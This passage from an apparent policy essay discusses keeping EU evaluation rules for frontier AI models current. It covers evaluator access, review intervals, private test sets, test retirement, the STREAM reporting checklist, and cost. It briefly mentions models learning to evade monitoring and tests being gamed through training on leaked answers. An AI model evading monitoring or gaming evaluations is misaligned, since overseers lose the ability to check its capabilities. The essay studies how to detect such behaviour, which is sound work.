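METR agrees that evaluators need deeper access to find out whether models are learning to evade monitoring, and it thinks a traditional pre-release test can't determine this. But the access METR refers to is "deep access to internal systems". Its evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol included incidents that OpenAI's internal monitoring had found, and activations can't replace that kind of information.

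Of the three recommendations, equal access for insiders and outsiders is the easiest to turn into a rule. It updates itself, because outsiders become entitled to a new kind of access as soon as the provider's own team relies on it. A regulator can also check it, since providers already have to describe both teams' access in their reports to the AI Office. But a provider whose own tests are poor would have to give outsiders very little, so the rule would still need to set a minimum level of access.

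Apollo Research suggests that EU guidelines could define what counts as "state of the art" access. The Code applies that term to evaluation methods and requires access to be adequate for those methods, so the guidelines would first have to define which methods are state of the art.

### Updating the rules

The Code's state-of-the-art clause can take in better evaluation methods without being amended, but the Code's fixed details, such as the example of 20 business days or the list of evaluator qualifications, have to be amended to keep up. Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews of codes of practice as appropriate, particularly when new standards emerge, but it sets no interval for these reviews.

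A fixed review date would keep such details from being forgotten, but it would do less to keep methods current. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose by 57 percentage points in eight months, and a change that large could easily happen between two annual reviews. The moving clause, by contrast, can change at any time, but nobody announces when it has.

*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) proposed a body of independent researchers that would publish updated evaluation standards about every twelve months, or sooner if the AI Act's scientific panel issued a qualified alert. The body would also approve outside evaluators and audit evaluations by providers, outside evaluators and the AI Office. The audits would help expose outdated methods, because someone other than the provider would examine how each test was run.

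The taskforce could be part of the scientific panel or of the AI Act's advisory forum. The panel already has the job of helping to develop evaluation methods, but its members must be independent of AI providers. The forum could include industry experts, who often know the newest techniques but would be helping to set standards for their own employers. The panel is the better choice if it can consult those experts without giving them a vote.

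Paskov and colleagues also list ways the taskforce could fail. It might not be able to match industry salaries, and the need for consensus could make it too slow. Extra paperwork could discourage new evaluators and leave existing ones less time to experiment. Published standards could create a false sense of security, because it is hard to measure whether they improve evaluations.

The EU already separates methods from legal text in cybersecurity. Under the EUCC, its certification scheme for the security of digital products, evaluators follow "state-of-the-art documents" that the authorities can update separately from the main rules. A similar document for AI might describe how to elicit hacking skills, including a minimum token budget and the features a harness needs. After a result like Astra's on ARC-AGI-3, the AI Office could replace that document without reopening the Code.

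Such documents could become a fixed list if providers did only what they describe. To prevent this, the AI Office could treat them as a minimum and still require providers to meet the state of the art, much as EU pollution law does with its best available techniques. The documents would also need a date after which providers could no longer rely on them.

International guidance has moved slowly so far. The network of government AI institutes dates from 2024 and had earlier work by the US standards agency NIST to build on, but the network's guidance still covers only automated question sets. According to the AI Security Institute, the network will next focus particularly on agentic capabilities. Evaluators will therefore have to work for some time without shared guidance on agentic tests, the kind that caused METR the most trouble.

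### Keeping tests useful for longer

Evaluators usually protect against leaked answers by keeping questions private. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by the Canadian AI Safety Institute, recommends withholding a large proportion of each test set. Withholding a few questions isn't enough, because developers can use the published ones to generate similar training material.

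A private set can also serve as a control for checking whether a model trained on the answers. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. A model that had trained on the answers should have shown the opposite pattern. Epoch AI doesn't consider the difference statistically significant. A score based on 20 problems has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way, so a leak that raised the score by ten points could go unnoticed.

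Keeping test questions secret also makes errors in them harder to find. Anyone could inspect the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, but very few people could check FrontierMath, where the estimated share of faulty problems rose from 7% to 42%. Evaluators should let an independent expert check their private questions, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.

Another solution is to use problems that nobody has solved. Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 open mathematical conjectures for *FrontierMath Erdős*. Models have to prove or disprove them in Lean, a programming language whose software checks each step of a proof. No answers can leak because none exist, and the test doesn't depend on a human answer key. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem. The set of unsolved problems will shrink as models solve them and the proofs become public.

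Evaluators can't use this approach for every risk. A model that solved an open problem in weapons biology would create the danger the test was meant to measure. Cybersecurity is somewhat easier, because software makers can fix the vulnerabilities a model finds. During OpenAI's test with recent vulnerabilities, Astra discovered two previously unknown ones, which OpenAI is disclosing to the software's maintainers.

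Rules could also retire tests when they meet a set condition. This would work better than a single time limit for all tests, since SWE-bench Verified lasted 18 months and other tests may last much longer or fail sooner. For example, a rule could stop providers from relying on a low score if an audit had found errors in more than 10% of the test's tasks, or if nobody had audited the test in the past year.

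Retirement should apply only to reassuring results. A provider shouldn't be able to dismiss a successful break-in because the test has expired.

Assessments of a model can also go out of date after its release. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 nearly tripled without any change to the model, because OpenAI improved the harness, which is the software around the model. If that had been a dangerous-capability test with a threshold of 30%, the model would have passed before the change and failed afterwards. A provider could rerun the tests closest to a threshold whenever a much better harness appears. This protects the public best when the provider still controls the model and can add safeguards or withdraw it, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

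### Reporting that exposes weak methods

None of these rules help if readers can't tell how a provider ran its tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. It is a checklist for the reports that developers publish with new models. Among other things, a report should state:

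- which version of the model the testers used and which safeguards were active
- how they elicited the model's abilities, and how many times they ran the test
- what result would rule a dangerous capability in or out
- how people performed on the same questions, or why that comparison isn't suitable
- how long the developer had to interpret the results before release

These details would have exposed several of the problems described above. A reader who knows that a model scored 62.7% in a harness that discards its reasoning can see that the score may be too low. STREAM also calls for predictions of how models will perform in the near future, which could show readers that a test is about to become saturated.

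The standard applies only to the report, not to the quality of the test, so a provider could earn full marks by honestly describing a useless test. Such a report is still valuable to a regulator, because details such as five runs without a scaffold show that the method was weak. Where details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and including a statement from that party in the report.

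The Canadian institute also wants evaluators to report the uncertainty in their scores. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, its score on similar questions would probably be between 74% and 89%, so another model that scores 87% isn't clearly better. But the institute warns that overly rigid standards can encourage gaming and limit innovation. A provider could learn to fill in a template well without improving its tests, so McCaslin and colleagues call their checklist "version 1" and plan to revise it.

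### Comparability and cost

Each update to an evaluation makes it harder to compare new results with old ones, as the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* shows. In November 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens because they kept running out, but it repeated the test only for some of the recent, high-performing models. In January 2026, it corrected one problem and reran that problem only on models that had scored above 10%. Both decisions saved money with little effect on the rankings at the top, but a single trend line through all the scores would compare models tested under different conditions.

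Evaluators can keep old and new results partly comparable by running both tests on the same models. Suppose the danger threshold on the old test is 50. Model A scores 40 on the old test and 10 on the new one, and model B scores 60 and 30. A score of 50 on the old test then corresponds to roughly 20 on the new one. A regulator would want results from more than two models before relying on this conversion.

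The overlap has to happen before models saturate the old test. Astra's 100% on ExploitBench can't be matched to a particular score on the newer version, because a much stronger model would also have scored 100%. Evaluators should therefore prepare the next test while the best models still score well below the maximum on the current one.

Running every test twice, once in each harness, is expensive. ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in both harnesses, and the listed costs add up to about $359,000 for one model on one test. Few outside evaluators could afford that for every risk. The AI Security Institute reports that INESIA, its French counterpart, advises evaluators with limited budgets to first ask which results would change a decision, then start with lightweight tests and go deeper only where those find something. A regulator following this advice would require the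 newest harness and a side-by-side comparison mainly for tests that decide whether a provider can release a model, though even the lightweight tests would need good elicitation.
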